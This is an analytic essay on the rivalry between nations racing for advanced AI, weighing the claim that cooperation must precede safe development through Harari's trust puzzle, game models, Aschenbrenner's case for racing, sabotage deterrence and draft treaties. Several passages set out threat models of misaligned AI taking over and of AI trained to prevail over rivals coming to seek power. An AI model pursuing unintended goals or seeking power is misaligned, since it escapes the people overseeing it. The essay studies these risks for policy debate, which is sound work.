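# Rivalry between nations and the safety of advanced AI: must cooperation come first?

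## The two claims and the terms needed to judge them

Companies in the United States and China are trying to build AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Most writers call this artificial general intelligence (AGI) and reserve "superintelligence" for AI far beyond people; "advanced AI" covers both. Many researchers fear a loss of control, in which AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend and people cannot stop them. Governments also fear that a rival will build advanced AI first. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to acquire AGI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). The two fears conflict, and people disagree about which should take priority. One camp holds the precondition claim,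 that nations cannot build advanced AI safely unless they cooperate first.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari, author of *Sapiens*, presents the case for putting cooperation first as a puzzle about trust. In *AI and the Paradox of Trust*, a talk to the China Development Forum in Beijing, Harari (2025) described two questions he puts to the people who lead AI development. He first asks why they move so fast despite the risks. Almost all reply that they would rather go carefully, but cannot trust their competitors to slow down too, and that if they slowed down alone, the most ruthless would dominate the world. He then asks whether they could trust the superintelligent AI they are building, and the same people say yes. Harari thinks they have this backwards, because people have thousands of years of experience with one another and almost none with AI.

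The answers seem to come from both American and Chinese companies. Keio University X Dignity Center's *Special Talk Event with Prof. Yuval Noah Harari* (2025) reports that, at a Tokyo event eight days earlier, Harari named OpenAI, Microsoft, Tencent and Baidu as companies whose people he had asked. These are private conversations retold by one participant, who names no individuals. The two answers also may not conflict, since a developer can test and retrain an AI system but not a foreign government. The order of events Harari draws from them matters more. He says people should "build more trust between humans before we develop truly superintelligent AI agents". He does not want all AI development to stop. In an October 2026 conversation printed in The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), he recommended using existing AI in medicine and transport, and added, "don't race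 to superintelligence".

### Three strengths of the precondition claim

"Cooperation must come first" can mean several things, and evidence that sinks one of them may leave another untouched.

The most demanding version of the claim, the trust-first version, is that nobody should build advanced AI until rival nations broadly trust one another. Harari leans towards it but never says how much trust is needed. In Beijing he asked for "more" trust, and in Tokyo for "enough" to bring AI under control. The Tokyo wording is hard to test because it defines the right amount of trust by the result, so any failure of control would mean there was not enough. As a claim about broad trust, however, the trust-first version can be tested. Cases where hostile states distrusted each other but still kept a dangerous technology in check by agreement would count against it.

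The agreement-first version requires less goodwill. Nations may go on disliking and suspecting one another, but none should build AI past some level of capability without an agreement that the others can check. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, come close to this view. They call international cooperation "an essential part of any strategy" for developing AGI without unacceptable risk of catastrophe, and they want it backed by verification (ways to check compliance without taking a party's word for it) and enforcement (penalties for cheating). Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, would limit such a treaty to projects aimed at superintelligence. They expect a treaty on all AI to fail because outsiders can hardly tell military from civilian uses. Refuting the agreement-first version would require showing that a state could build advanced AI safely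 while its rival was still racing.

On the modest version, cooperation lowers the risk but safety does not strictly require it, so a state without a willing partner could still do useful things. This fits Rendall and colleagues' recommendation that the United States pursue safety through both its own efforts and joint ones. The modest version is by far the easiest to support. Proof that rivalry raises the danger is enough to support it, but not the other two versions, on which no safe route exists without trust or without a checked agreement. Advocates often switch between the modest version and the stronger ones.

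A good deal also hangs on the word "safely". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five kinds of AI catastrophe, by which they mean at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad:

- AI with the wrong goals takes over.
- A person or group uses obedient AI to seize world power.
- A state starts a war to stop a rival from getting AGI.
- Repeated disruptions weaken societies until they collapse.
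- People hand power to AI bit by bit under competitive pressure.

Better engineering of an AI system's goals removes only the risk of a takeover by AI with the wrong goals. A careful state might have complete control of its own AI and still provoke an attack by building it. The precondition claim, that cooperation must come first, is therefore much more plausible, though still not proved, if "safe" covers war and the abuse of power as well as whether the AI does what its makers intend. It is hard to defend if "safe" means only the latter.

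The opposing claim is that the more careful side should build advanced AI first, because no state can count on a distrusted rival to hold back, and whoever builds it first may gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every other state. The critical essay *The Hopium Wars* quotes a passage in which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposes that a coalition of democracies seek a clear lead, "even just a temporary one".

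### The security dilemma and two games

Both camps rely on the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, so both arm even if neither wants conquest. Suppose a government buys many AI chips only to avoid falling behind. Its rival can see the chips but not the motive, and the chips could also help design weapons or run cyberattacks. So the rival buys chips too, and the first government concludes that it was right to worry. AI may be especially prone to this because, as Rendall and colleagues note, governments can't count AI capability the way they count planes or missiles, and two governments may disagree about who is ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that racing can become a "self-fulfilling prophecy", because a state that races persuades its rival that racing is necessary.

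This explains how two states might start a race even though both would have preferred to avoid one. Whether they could stop it depends on what each would do if it were *sure* that the other was holding back. Game theory gives two standard answers.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither races than if both do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use this game, with the payoffs below, to set out the view they oppose. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's, and higher is better.

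| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B by the same reasoning, so they end with 2 each when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Mutual racing is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices that neither side can improve on by changing only its own choice.

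Now change one payoff. Let mutual restraint be worth 5 to each side instead of 3, and leave everything else as it was.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A now does worse by racing, because 4 is less than 5. Mutual restraint is therefore stable, but so is mutual racing, since A still prefers 2 to 0 when B races. This is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it fears the other will race. Cutting the payoff for racing alone from 4 to below 3 would have had the same effect, because mutual restraint is stable as long as each side prefers it to racing alone.

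How sure must A be of B? Let *p* be the probability, in A's eyes, that B holds back. Holding back is then worth 5*p* to A, and racing is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Holding back is better once *p* exceeds two thirds. In general, write *C* for mutual restraint, *W* for racing alone, *R* for mutual racing and *L* for holding back alone. When *C* exceeds *W* and *R* exceeds *L*, A should hold back if

*p* > (*R* − *L*) / [(*R* − *L*) + (*C* − *W*)].

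Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They use payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. These payoffs lower the threshold to one in nine, which is why they argue that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. The result depends on the numbers chosen, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to rely only on the order of the payoffs in their own tables.

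The order of the payoffs is open to dispute. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma with three changes. They cut the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, for the added risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a decisive strategic advantage may not follow. They then raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, for the benefits of cooperation. With only the two cuts, A gets 3 whether or not it races if B holds back, and still does better by racing if B races. Racing is no longer strictly better in every case, as they point out, but it is never worse. The argument therefore depends on the increase to 5, which a sceptic about cooperation will dispute.

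What an agreement has to contain depends on which game describes the race. Verification lets each side see what the other is doing but doesn't change the payoffs. That can be enough in a trust dilemma, because neither side wants to cheat if the other is complying. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, A would race even if it knew for certain that B was holding back, so the parties also need penalties heavy enough to change the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states could do this when survival is at stake, so their hopes for a treaty depend heavily on the race being a trust dilemma.

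### Enmity and distrust

Harari's developers gave two reasons for hurrying without separating them. They expected competitors not to slow down, and they thought ruthless people would control the world if those competitors won. The first reason is distrust, which is doubt that a rival will keep a promise or means what it says. The second is enmity, which is how bad a rival's success is for you, on a scale from 0 (you are indifferent) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). In the tables, distrust lowers *p* and enmity lowers *L*, the payoff for holding back while the other side wins.

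An example from Katzke and Futerman shows the difference. In it, the United States believes it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds itself, and that China has a 20 percent chance of building one if the United States holds back. It considers Chinese dominance exactly as bad as loss of control, so enmity is 1. The United States therefore builds, because waiting is twice as likely to lead to an equally bad outcome.

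There are two ways to reverse that decision. Inspections might persuade American officials that the chance of a Chinese project is under 10 percent. They would then wait, even if they dreaded a Chinese victory as much as before. Alternatively, enmity could fall while the estimated chance of a Chinese project stayed at 20 percent. Suppose that a Chinese project would carry the same 10 percent chance of loss of control. The expected harm from waiting is then 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9*e*), where *e* is enmity and a disaster counts as 1. This falls below the expected harm from building, 0.1, once *e* is less than about 0.44. Inspectors cannot lower enmity. That would take a change in what each side expects to suffer under the other, for instance through a believable promise to share power or benefits.

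Fear of a rival's victory and the expectation that it will cheat can each exist without much of the other. Two companies in one country may hardly care which of them wins, yet each may expect the other to break a promise to slow down. Two hostile governments that can inspect each other's data centres may dread each other's victory but be confident that neither is cheating.

"Trust" also has a technical meaning, narrower than Harari's. The political scientist Andrew Kydd, quoted in E-IR's *Does Cooperation at the International Level Require Trust?*, defines it as a belief that the other side is willing to return cooperation and would not prefer to exploit it. In terms of the tables, A trusts B when A believes that B has the payoffs of the trust dilemma. Two states could both have those payoffs and still race because each wrongly believes the other does not. Wheeler (2008), drawing on the philosopher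 Martin Hollis, argues that this definition requires too little, because real trust includes a readiness to give up some advantage of one's own. The trust-first version seems to need Hollis's kind of trust. Kydd's kind is enough for the agreement-first version, and good inspections might make up for a shortage of it.

### What each kind of evidence could show

Formal models identify conditions under which competitors would race or hold back. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* analyses firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and derives a critical number of firms above which they race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could instead lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Both results can be correct because they start from different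 assumptions. The models alone cannot establish whether Washington and Beijing meet those assumptions.

Experiments record how players behave, and they are most useful where theory cannot predict that behaviour. A trust dilemma has two stable outcomes, and the payoffs alone do not determine which one the players will reach. Researchers can have people or language models play such a game and count how often they reach each outcome. However, these subjects play for small sums or for nothing, and none of them has to answer to military leaders.

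History provides evidence with real outcomes and stakes, but from other technologies. It can show whether distrustful rivals have ever managed to limit a weapon they feared, which bears directly on any general rule that trust must come first but less directly on AI. In his conversation in The Nerve, Harari himself rejects the comparison with the atom bomb because people decide what to do with nuclear energy, whereas AI can make decisions by itself. If the difference is as large as he thinks, historical evidence is weak both when it counts against him, as a successful nuclear treaty does, and when it supports him, as the disasters of past arms races do.

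## The arguments for racing and for agreeing first

The best-known argument that the careful side should build advanced AI first comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI and then published the book-length *Situational Awareness* (2024). Most of the argument is in its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*. Aschenbrenner also had money at stake, since, as Lawfare noted, he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund on the same thesis. That is a good reason to check his premises, but it doesn't refute them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, reconstruct the view as four premises, here in slightly sharper form:

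1. Advanced AI is feasible soon.
2. Whoever controls it while rivals do not gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A nation's security depends on who gets that advantage, and an authoritarian winner would be a disaster.
4. A rival is racing already or probably will.

Hardly anyone in this debate now disputes that advanced AI may be near. Aschenbrenner expected it as soon as 2027. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields could arrive as early as 2026. By October 2026, according to Rendall and colleagues, many people expected AGI within a decade and a few thought it had already arrived.

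The claim about decisive advantage needs more support. Aschenbrenner argues from the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner reasons that a billion automated scientists could compress a century of military invention into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years in superintelligence would be as decisive as the coalition's. He thinks it would even defeat nuclear deterrence, because better sensors could find submarines, tiny drones could sabotage launchers, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. The Gulf War shows what a 20-year lead can do to a state without nuclear weapons, but it cannot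 show that AI would produce such a lead in two years.

Aschenbrenner fears that if an authoritarian state wins the race, its regime might never fall. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order, but a dictator with superintelligence could use robots that always obey and lie detectors that find every dissenter. Aschenbrenner says he does not know what the right values are, and wants to preserve societies that can discover and correct their mistakes.

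Aschenbrenner's claim about China was a forecast, and he did not say that China was already racing. In 2024 he thought Chinese companies were well behind, and he described what would happen "if and when the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] wakes up to AGI". He expected that China would then build more than the United States could, because it had added about as much electricity capacity in ten years as the whole United States has, and that it would steal the algorithms it lacked.

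Amodei's 2024 essay, quoted by Katzke and Futerman, urged a coalition of democracies to "use AI to achieve robust military superiority". Anthropic, the company he runs, wants the United States and its allies to stay ahead, and has since argued in a statement on AI leadership in 2028 that they could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by closing gaps in export controls and stopping Chinese labs from using American models' answers to copy them. It also supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety. The US government has been blunter about wanting to win. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in the title, and in September 2026 President Trump was still proclaiming, as Rendall and colleagues quote him, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

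Slogans about winning the AI race don't specify the point at which a country would have won. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that nobody holds a race for GDP, because it has no such point. If AI brings steady gains in wealth and weaponry, a country that falls behind can catch up, and being first matters much less. The case for racing therefore depends on the premise that the first country to get there would gain a decisive advantage.

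Even if all four premises are true, it does not follow that a state should race. Supporters of racing must also assume that it reduces the danger from the rival by more than it increases all other dangers combined. The two camps disagree mainly about this unstated assumption.

### Using a lead to buy safety

Aschenbrenner does take the other dangers seriously, and he argues that a large lead would give a country time to address them. He expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up their own improvement by doing AI research. In his view, a country with a two-month lead would have to rush through it, while one with a two-year lead could "cash in" part of that lead, for example by stopping for six months at a critical moment or by moving much of its computing power from capability to alignment research (work on making AI pursue the aims its makers intend).

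Aschenbrenner also wants cooperation, but only once American victory is clear. Washington would then offer China a deal. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI, and in return would get a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee of non-interference.

He thinks a treaty made earlier would collapse because countries would gain too much by cheating. Arms control in the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so neither could gain much from building a few more in secret. But if a few months' lead in AI would be decisive, a country could get that lead by cheating. This is a serious objection to any agreement that relies on goodwill, and anyone proposing a treaty has to answer it.

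A safety lead makes people safer only if whoever has it slows down. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner simply assumed the United States would want to. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence has the right goals.

Katzke and Futerman go further and argue that seeking a lead is self-defeating. They say an American project could avoid a serious risk of war only if one of three things were true. The first is that China doesn't grasp what superintelligence means, but then China isn't racing and the United States has no reason to race either. The second is that the United States hides its progress, but its power use, construction and supply chains would reveal it, and even the Manhattan Project's secrets leaked to the Soviet Union. The third is that China holds back from attacking because it still expects to win, but it would expect that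 only in a close race, which leaves the leader no time to spare for safety.

A fourth possibility is that China understands the stakes and knows it is losing, but still does not dare to strike a nuclear power. Katzke and Futerman reply that it might try a limited strike, with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, and gamble that the war would stay small. They may be right, but they do not estimate how likely China would be to take that gamble.

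Aschenbrenner's offer to China is partly meant to prevent such an attack. But the timing is poor, because he would make the offer when American victory was already clear. China would then have the strongest reason to strike and the least power to hold Washington to its promise.

### How rivalry could make AI unsafe

Rivalry cuts the time for testing. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's example, racing doubles the speed of development, so researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before a stronger one replaces it, and they learn less about safety at every level of capability. Competition also draws people and computing power away from safety work.

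Racing also makes the remaining tests less useful. In a model that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, developers are safe as long as their strongest system stays below the level they know how to handle. Tests can show that they are about to cross that level, but this helps little if competition keeps them from stopping.

Supporters of racing answer that slowing down would also slow safety research, because safety researchers need powerful models to study and may soon get help from them. This argument has some merit, but it supports building the next model, not rushing to build the one after it. Researchers have longer to study each model if its successor arrives later.

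Rivalry may also change how much danger officials will accept. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall the fear that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of this at three in a million. They warn that officials who dread losing to a rival might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI.

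Racing also does harm by encouraging secrecy. A state that wants to keep its lead hides its methods, which prevents outside experts from reviewing them, the public from debating them, and researchers in rival countries from working together on safety. Preventing joint safety work is especially wasteful, since no state benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. Even so, rivals can share safety methods. Rendall and colleagues note that during the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

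A state that expects to lose the race may attack first, for example by striking data centres or chip factories before its rival gains the advantage. Rendall and colleagues are unsure how likely this is. They find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war over what looks like harmless research, and suspect that many leaders would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba, and think an attack more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add a danger that could arise without superintelligence. A government that merely believes its rival's AI can locate its missiles and submarines may put its nuclear forces on hair-trigger alert.

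Finally, the winner may misuse its AI. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI able to dominate other states would also let the few people in charge of it dominate their own country. These people might be the heads of one company or part of the security services. Legislatures and courts could do little to restrain a project that moved fast and in secret, so an American victory could end the democracy it was supposed to protect. A supporter of racing can reply that a risk of tyranny at home is better than the certainty of tyranny from abroad. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate the probability of either. A joint international project could also concentrate power, although the haste and secrecy of a race make this harder to prevent.

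### What the critics grant and what they deny

The critics of racing accept much of the case for it, but they do not all accept the same parts.

| | Advanced AI may be near | The winner could dominate | An authoritarian winner would be a disaster | A rival will race anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Grant | Grant at first, then doubt | Grant | Grant at first, then deny |
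| Katzke and Futerman | Grant as possible | Assume | Grant, but fear an American winner too | Deny that it is inevitable |
| Rendall and colleagues | Grant as likely | Leave open | Grant, but fear dictators at home too | Deny that it is clear |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Grant | Grant, but expect rivals to stop it | Grant | Grant |

Katzke and Futerman argue that the more firmly someone believes superintelligence would give a state a decisive advantage, the more dangerous they should consider racing. If a superintelligence could defeat any army, losing control of it would threaten the survival of the state that built it. Its abilities would also have to improve suddenly, because other states would keep up or intervene if progress were gradual. Sudden improvement would leave researchers the least time to adapt their methods of control. The argument will not persuade someone who thinks control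 is easy at any speed, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that leading the race would give a state a decisive advantage. They picture AI progress as a series of numbered levels. AI at level 30 might crush an opponent at level 15 but not one at level 29, and it may be hard for anyone to get 15 levels ahead. A state can also lose its lead if spies steal a finished model. On one five-step scale of computer security, companies in 2025 had reached about step two or three, while only step five would stop a determined operation by a powerful state. An intelligence explosion might still open a large gap, but it would also make it more likely that nobody controls the leading AI, in which case no state would have the advantage.

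These arguments do not refute someone who is certain that the rival will race whatever happens. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a state should do in that case, and they consider such certainty unrealistic, partly because a state that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. Their case against racing therefore depends on a factual claim about China's intentions, which Rendall and colleagues also make and their opponents reject.

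### Sabotage as a substitute for trust

The safety researcher Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Schmidt, and Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, accept more of Aschenbrenner's picture than the other critics do. They still reject a race for monopoly, because China would not wait for it to succeed. They also reject a voluntary halt, because armies want the same capabilities that would trigger the halt.

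*Superintelligence Strategy* instead proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a stand-off modelled on nuclear deterrence. Any state that tries to gain dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They have a motive to do so because the state could use the AI against them or lose control of it, which would endanger everyone.

Rival states would start with spying, then turn to hidden sabotage, such as insiders tampering with training data, and open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants. Missile strikes on data centres would be a late resort, followed only by wider hostilities. A state could bury its data centres, but construction would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total.

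If this worked, it would count against the trust-first version of the precondition claim, because fear alone would hold the rivals back. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that the stand-off needs no "lengthy treaty negotiations". But even mutual sabotage seems to need a little cooperation, because their plans for maintaining the stand-off include openness about data centres, clear warnings about what would provoke an attack, and formal understandings not to fortify. They compare these to the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited their missile defences.

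The main weakness of sabotage is that it may stop working. AI could help companies find and fix the holes in their security. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if spies and hackers can no longer get in, a state would have to threaten a nuclear power with missile strikes over a training run it might have misjudged. Better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers do without giant data centres, leaving no obvious target. For these reasons, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect the stand-off to be temporary, and they are unsure whether states should attempt it at all. It might buy time to negotiate, but it could also make the two sides too hostile to do so.

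### Proposals that put agreement first

The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants an immediate halt to progress in general AI capabilities. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for the United States and China that other countries could join. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) goes through its fifteen articles. The main terms are these:

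- **Training.** Developers must report any training run above 10²² floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps a computer performs) and may not exceed 10²⁴. Further training of an existing model may not exceed 10²³.
- **Chips.** Owners must move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities.
- **Research.** Governments must restrict work that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating harder to detect.
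- **Enforcement.** Members may respond to an attempt at superintelligence with sanctions and, in an emergency, with narrow cyber or military attacks.
- **Withdrawal.** A state must give 12 months' notice, during which the others may make sure that it cannot go on to build superintelligence.

The training limit is severe. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models, starting with GPT-4, with more than 10²⁵ operations each, and the limit is less than a tenth of what any of them used.

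The treaty does not require the two countries to trust each other. Inspectors from both would have to approve each monitored run on site, either country could ask for an inspection at short notice, and both would keep using their own intelligence agencies. MIRI suggests that the two governments work up to the treaty in steps. They would first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, then set up direct lines between officials and give advance notice of large training runs. Abecassis compares the result to the defensive coalitions that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat.

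The low ceiling also helps answer Aschenbrenner's objection about cheating. If the side that cheats starts far below superintelligence and has few unmonitored chips, the other side has longer to notice and respond. How much longer depends on how fast algorithms improve, which is why the treaty restricts research as well as hardware. In the version published in July 2026, Scher and colleagues thought the plan would be technically sufficient at the time, but that technical progress could weaken it. They conceded that the political will did not exist.

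Enforcement looks like the weak point. A council, at first just the United States and China, would judge violations by unanimous consent, so an accused superpower could apparently block a finding against itself. The other could still act alone under the article on force, but that would return both to the stand-off that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. Katzke and Futerman would worry less about this because they think fear of an AI race may be enough to enforce an agreement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the penalties would have to be very strong, and so far see few concrete proposals for them.

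The second proposal is to build the technology more slowly. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario subtitled "Plan A", as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group believes people cannot prevent superintelligence but can postpone it until the world is ready.

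In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A's text, calls a joint regulatory regime with China the plan's "linchpin". The American officials in the scenario want to slow down, but their analysts insist that China would carry on without them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Luisa Rodriguez in a podcast interview that he wants a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, followed by a decade of careful progress (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). According to *Executive summary*, an outside summary by hardlyworking1, both countries would declare their computing power and pause training for a time, then resume it under "Total Research Transparency". Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* explains that this would let each country take its time without worrying that the other was cutting corners.

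*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes the openness but objects that the plan "contains only half of a deal". The plan covers how the two governments would see each other's computing but has no procedure for deciding what to do next. Without one, the governments could learn from inspectors that a new system existed and then deadlock over whether it was safe.

Both proposals belong to the agreement-first version of the precondition claim. They usefully describe an agreement that distrustful states might accept, but neither shows that every other route fails. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state could act alone by finding better ways to align AI and giving them away. Other countries would probably adopt these methods out of self-interest. That would lower the risk without a treaty, though it would not stop a government determined to hurry.

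### Does distrust spoil the product, or only rush it?

Harari's puzzle about developers who trust their AI but not their competitors hints that people who distrust one another cannot make an AI that deserves trust, which would be a worse problem than a shortage of time. Hurry and distrust can each occur without the other. Friendly companies might rush to release a product because customers are waiting, and skip tests even though none of them fears the others. Two hostile states with an enforceable agreement that gives each of them ten years might test thoroughly and still loathe each other.

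Most of the harm to testing that the critics describe comes from hurry. If hurry were the only problem, rivals would not need to become friends. Anything that gave them more time would help, whether a treaty, a stand-off or a long lead that its holder was willing to use for testing.

But the second case leaves a problem that more time does not solve. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that states in a long stand-off would want AI that favours their own side, polices the rival and pushes back against it. Training a system to prevail over a powerful opponent may reward it for seeking power, and it might then seek power over others too. Distrust would then affect what the AI is like as well as how quickly it arrives. This mechanism is plausible, but its size has not been measured, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say the additional effect of the stand-off is unclear because states would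 train AI to serve their own interests in any case.

It also matters who has to trust the AI. An AI that perfectly obeyed Washington might deserve Washington's trust and still frighten Beijing, and more testing would only make it more reliable at carrying out orders that Beijing fears. Harari's inference is strongest here, because both governments would accept such a system only if they agreed on what it may do and who may command it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list minimal shared standards for the values AI should follow among the things rivals could work on together. Such standards would require an agreement and some way of checking it, but the rivals would not necessarily have to like each other.

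## Game models of states racing for a dangerous technology

The critics of racing explain how hurry cuts into testing, but they do not work out how much safety a sensible competitor would give up, or what would stop it from giving up more. Game theorists have tried to calculate this. In the models below, everybody races and each competitor chooses how careful to be, whereas in the two-by-two tables above each side chooses between racing and holding back.

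Most of this work builds on a short report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is how fast it could build the AI if it took no precautions. It then picks a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is

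score = *c* − *s*.

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. The AI works with probability *s*, which depends only on the winning team's safety, and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, where *e* is enmity. The model does not include distrust, because the teams make no promises.

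Teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. Since a team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions, *μ* measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If *μ* is 10, that one point seldom changes the winner. If *μ* is 0.1, a team can beat a much more capable rival by cutting safety slightly.

### How much safety a team gives up

In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. This is plausible because, as Armstrong and colleagues note, an AI developer may know its own resources well and still not know how hard AI is to build.

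All the teams know the same things, so we can look for an equilibrium in which they all choose the same safety level *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. We then consider what happens if one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*.

Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Each extra win replaces a rival's victory, worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the team, with its own, worth *s*. The difference is *es*, so the team gains *εes*/*μ*. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now less likely to work. That costs it *ε*/*n*. The team has no reason to move in either direction when the gain equals the cost:

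*es*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*).

Safety cannot exceed 1, so teams take every precaution if *μ* is at least *en*. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*).

With two teams, *μ* = 1 and full enmity, each team chooses a safety of 0.5 and expects a payoff of 0.25. If one team cuts its safety to 0.4, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 59.5 percent, but its AI works only 40 percent of the time, so its expected payoff falls to 0.238. Raising safety to 0.6 also lowers the expected payoff, to 0.243. Neither team can gain by changing its safety alone, so the chance of disaster stays at 50 percent.

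The formula supports the modest version of the precondition claim, since danger grows with enmity and the number of teams, but it doesn't support the stronger versions. Two teams with the most enmity the model allows will still take every precaution once *μ* reaches 2, even without trust or a treaty. Nobody has measured *μ* for advanced AI, though. Armstrong and colleagues think the technology largely determines it, and suggest steering research towards methods that offer little reward for taking risks.

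### What the teams know about each other

In this version of the model, each team knows its own capability, *x*, but not its rivals'. A strong team can be careful and still expect to win. A weak team wins only if all the others are even weaker, so it loses little by cutting its safety.

The derivation has one extra step. If safety rises with capability at a rate *s*′, a team's score rises at the rate 1 − *s*′. A cut of *ε* therefore lets a team overtake rivals who are up to *ε*/(1 − *s*′) more capable than it is. Balancing the gain against the cost, as before, gives

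*e*(*n* − 1)*s*/(1 − *s*′) = *x*.

The solution is *s* = *x*/*K*, again capped at 1, where *K* = *en* − *e* + 1. The most capable team always wins, so the probability of disaster is the average of 1 − *s* over the capabilities the winner might have:

- 1 − *nμ*/[(*n* + 1)*K*] if *μ* is less than *K*
- *K*ⁿ/[(*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ] if *μ* is *K* or more

Finally, let every team know every capability. Only the gap between the top two, Δ, now matters. To overtake a leader whose safety is *s*, the second team must drop its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. Winning is then worth about *s* − Δ to it, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. It has no reason to attack as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses Δ/*e*, or 1 if the gap is at least as large as *e*. Averaging over all possible gaps gives the probability of disaster:

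- 1 − *μ*/[*e*(*n* + 1)] if *μ* is less than *e*
- 1 − *μ*/[*e*(*n* + 1)] + (*μ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/[*e*(*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ] if *μ* is *e* or more

With *μ* = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

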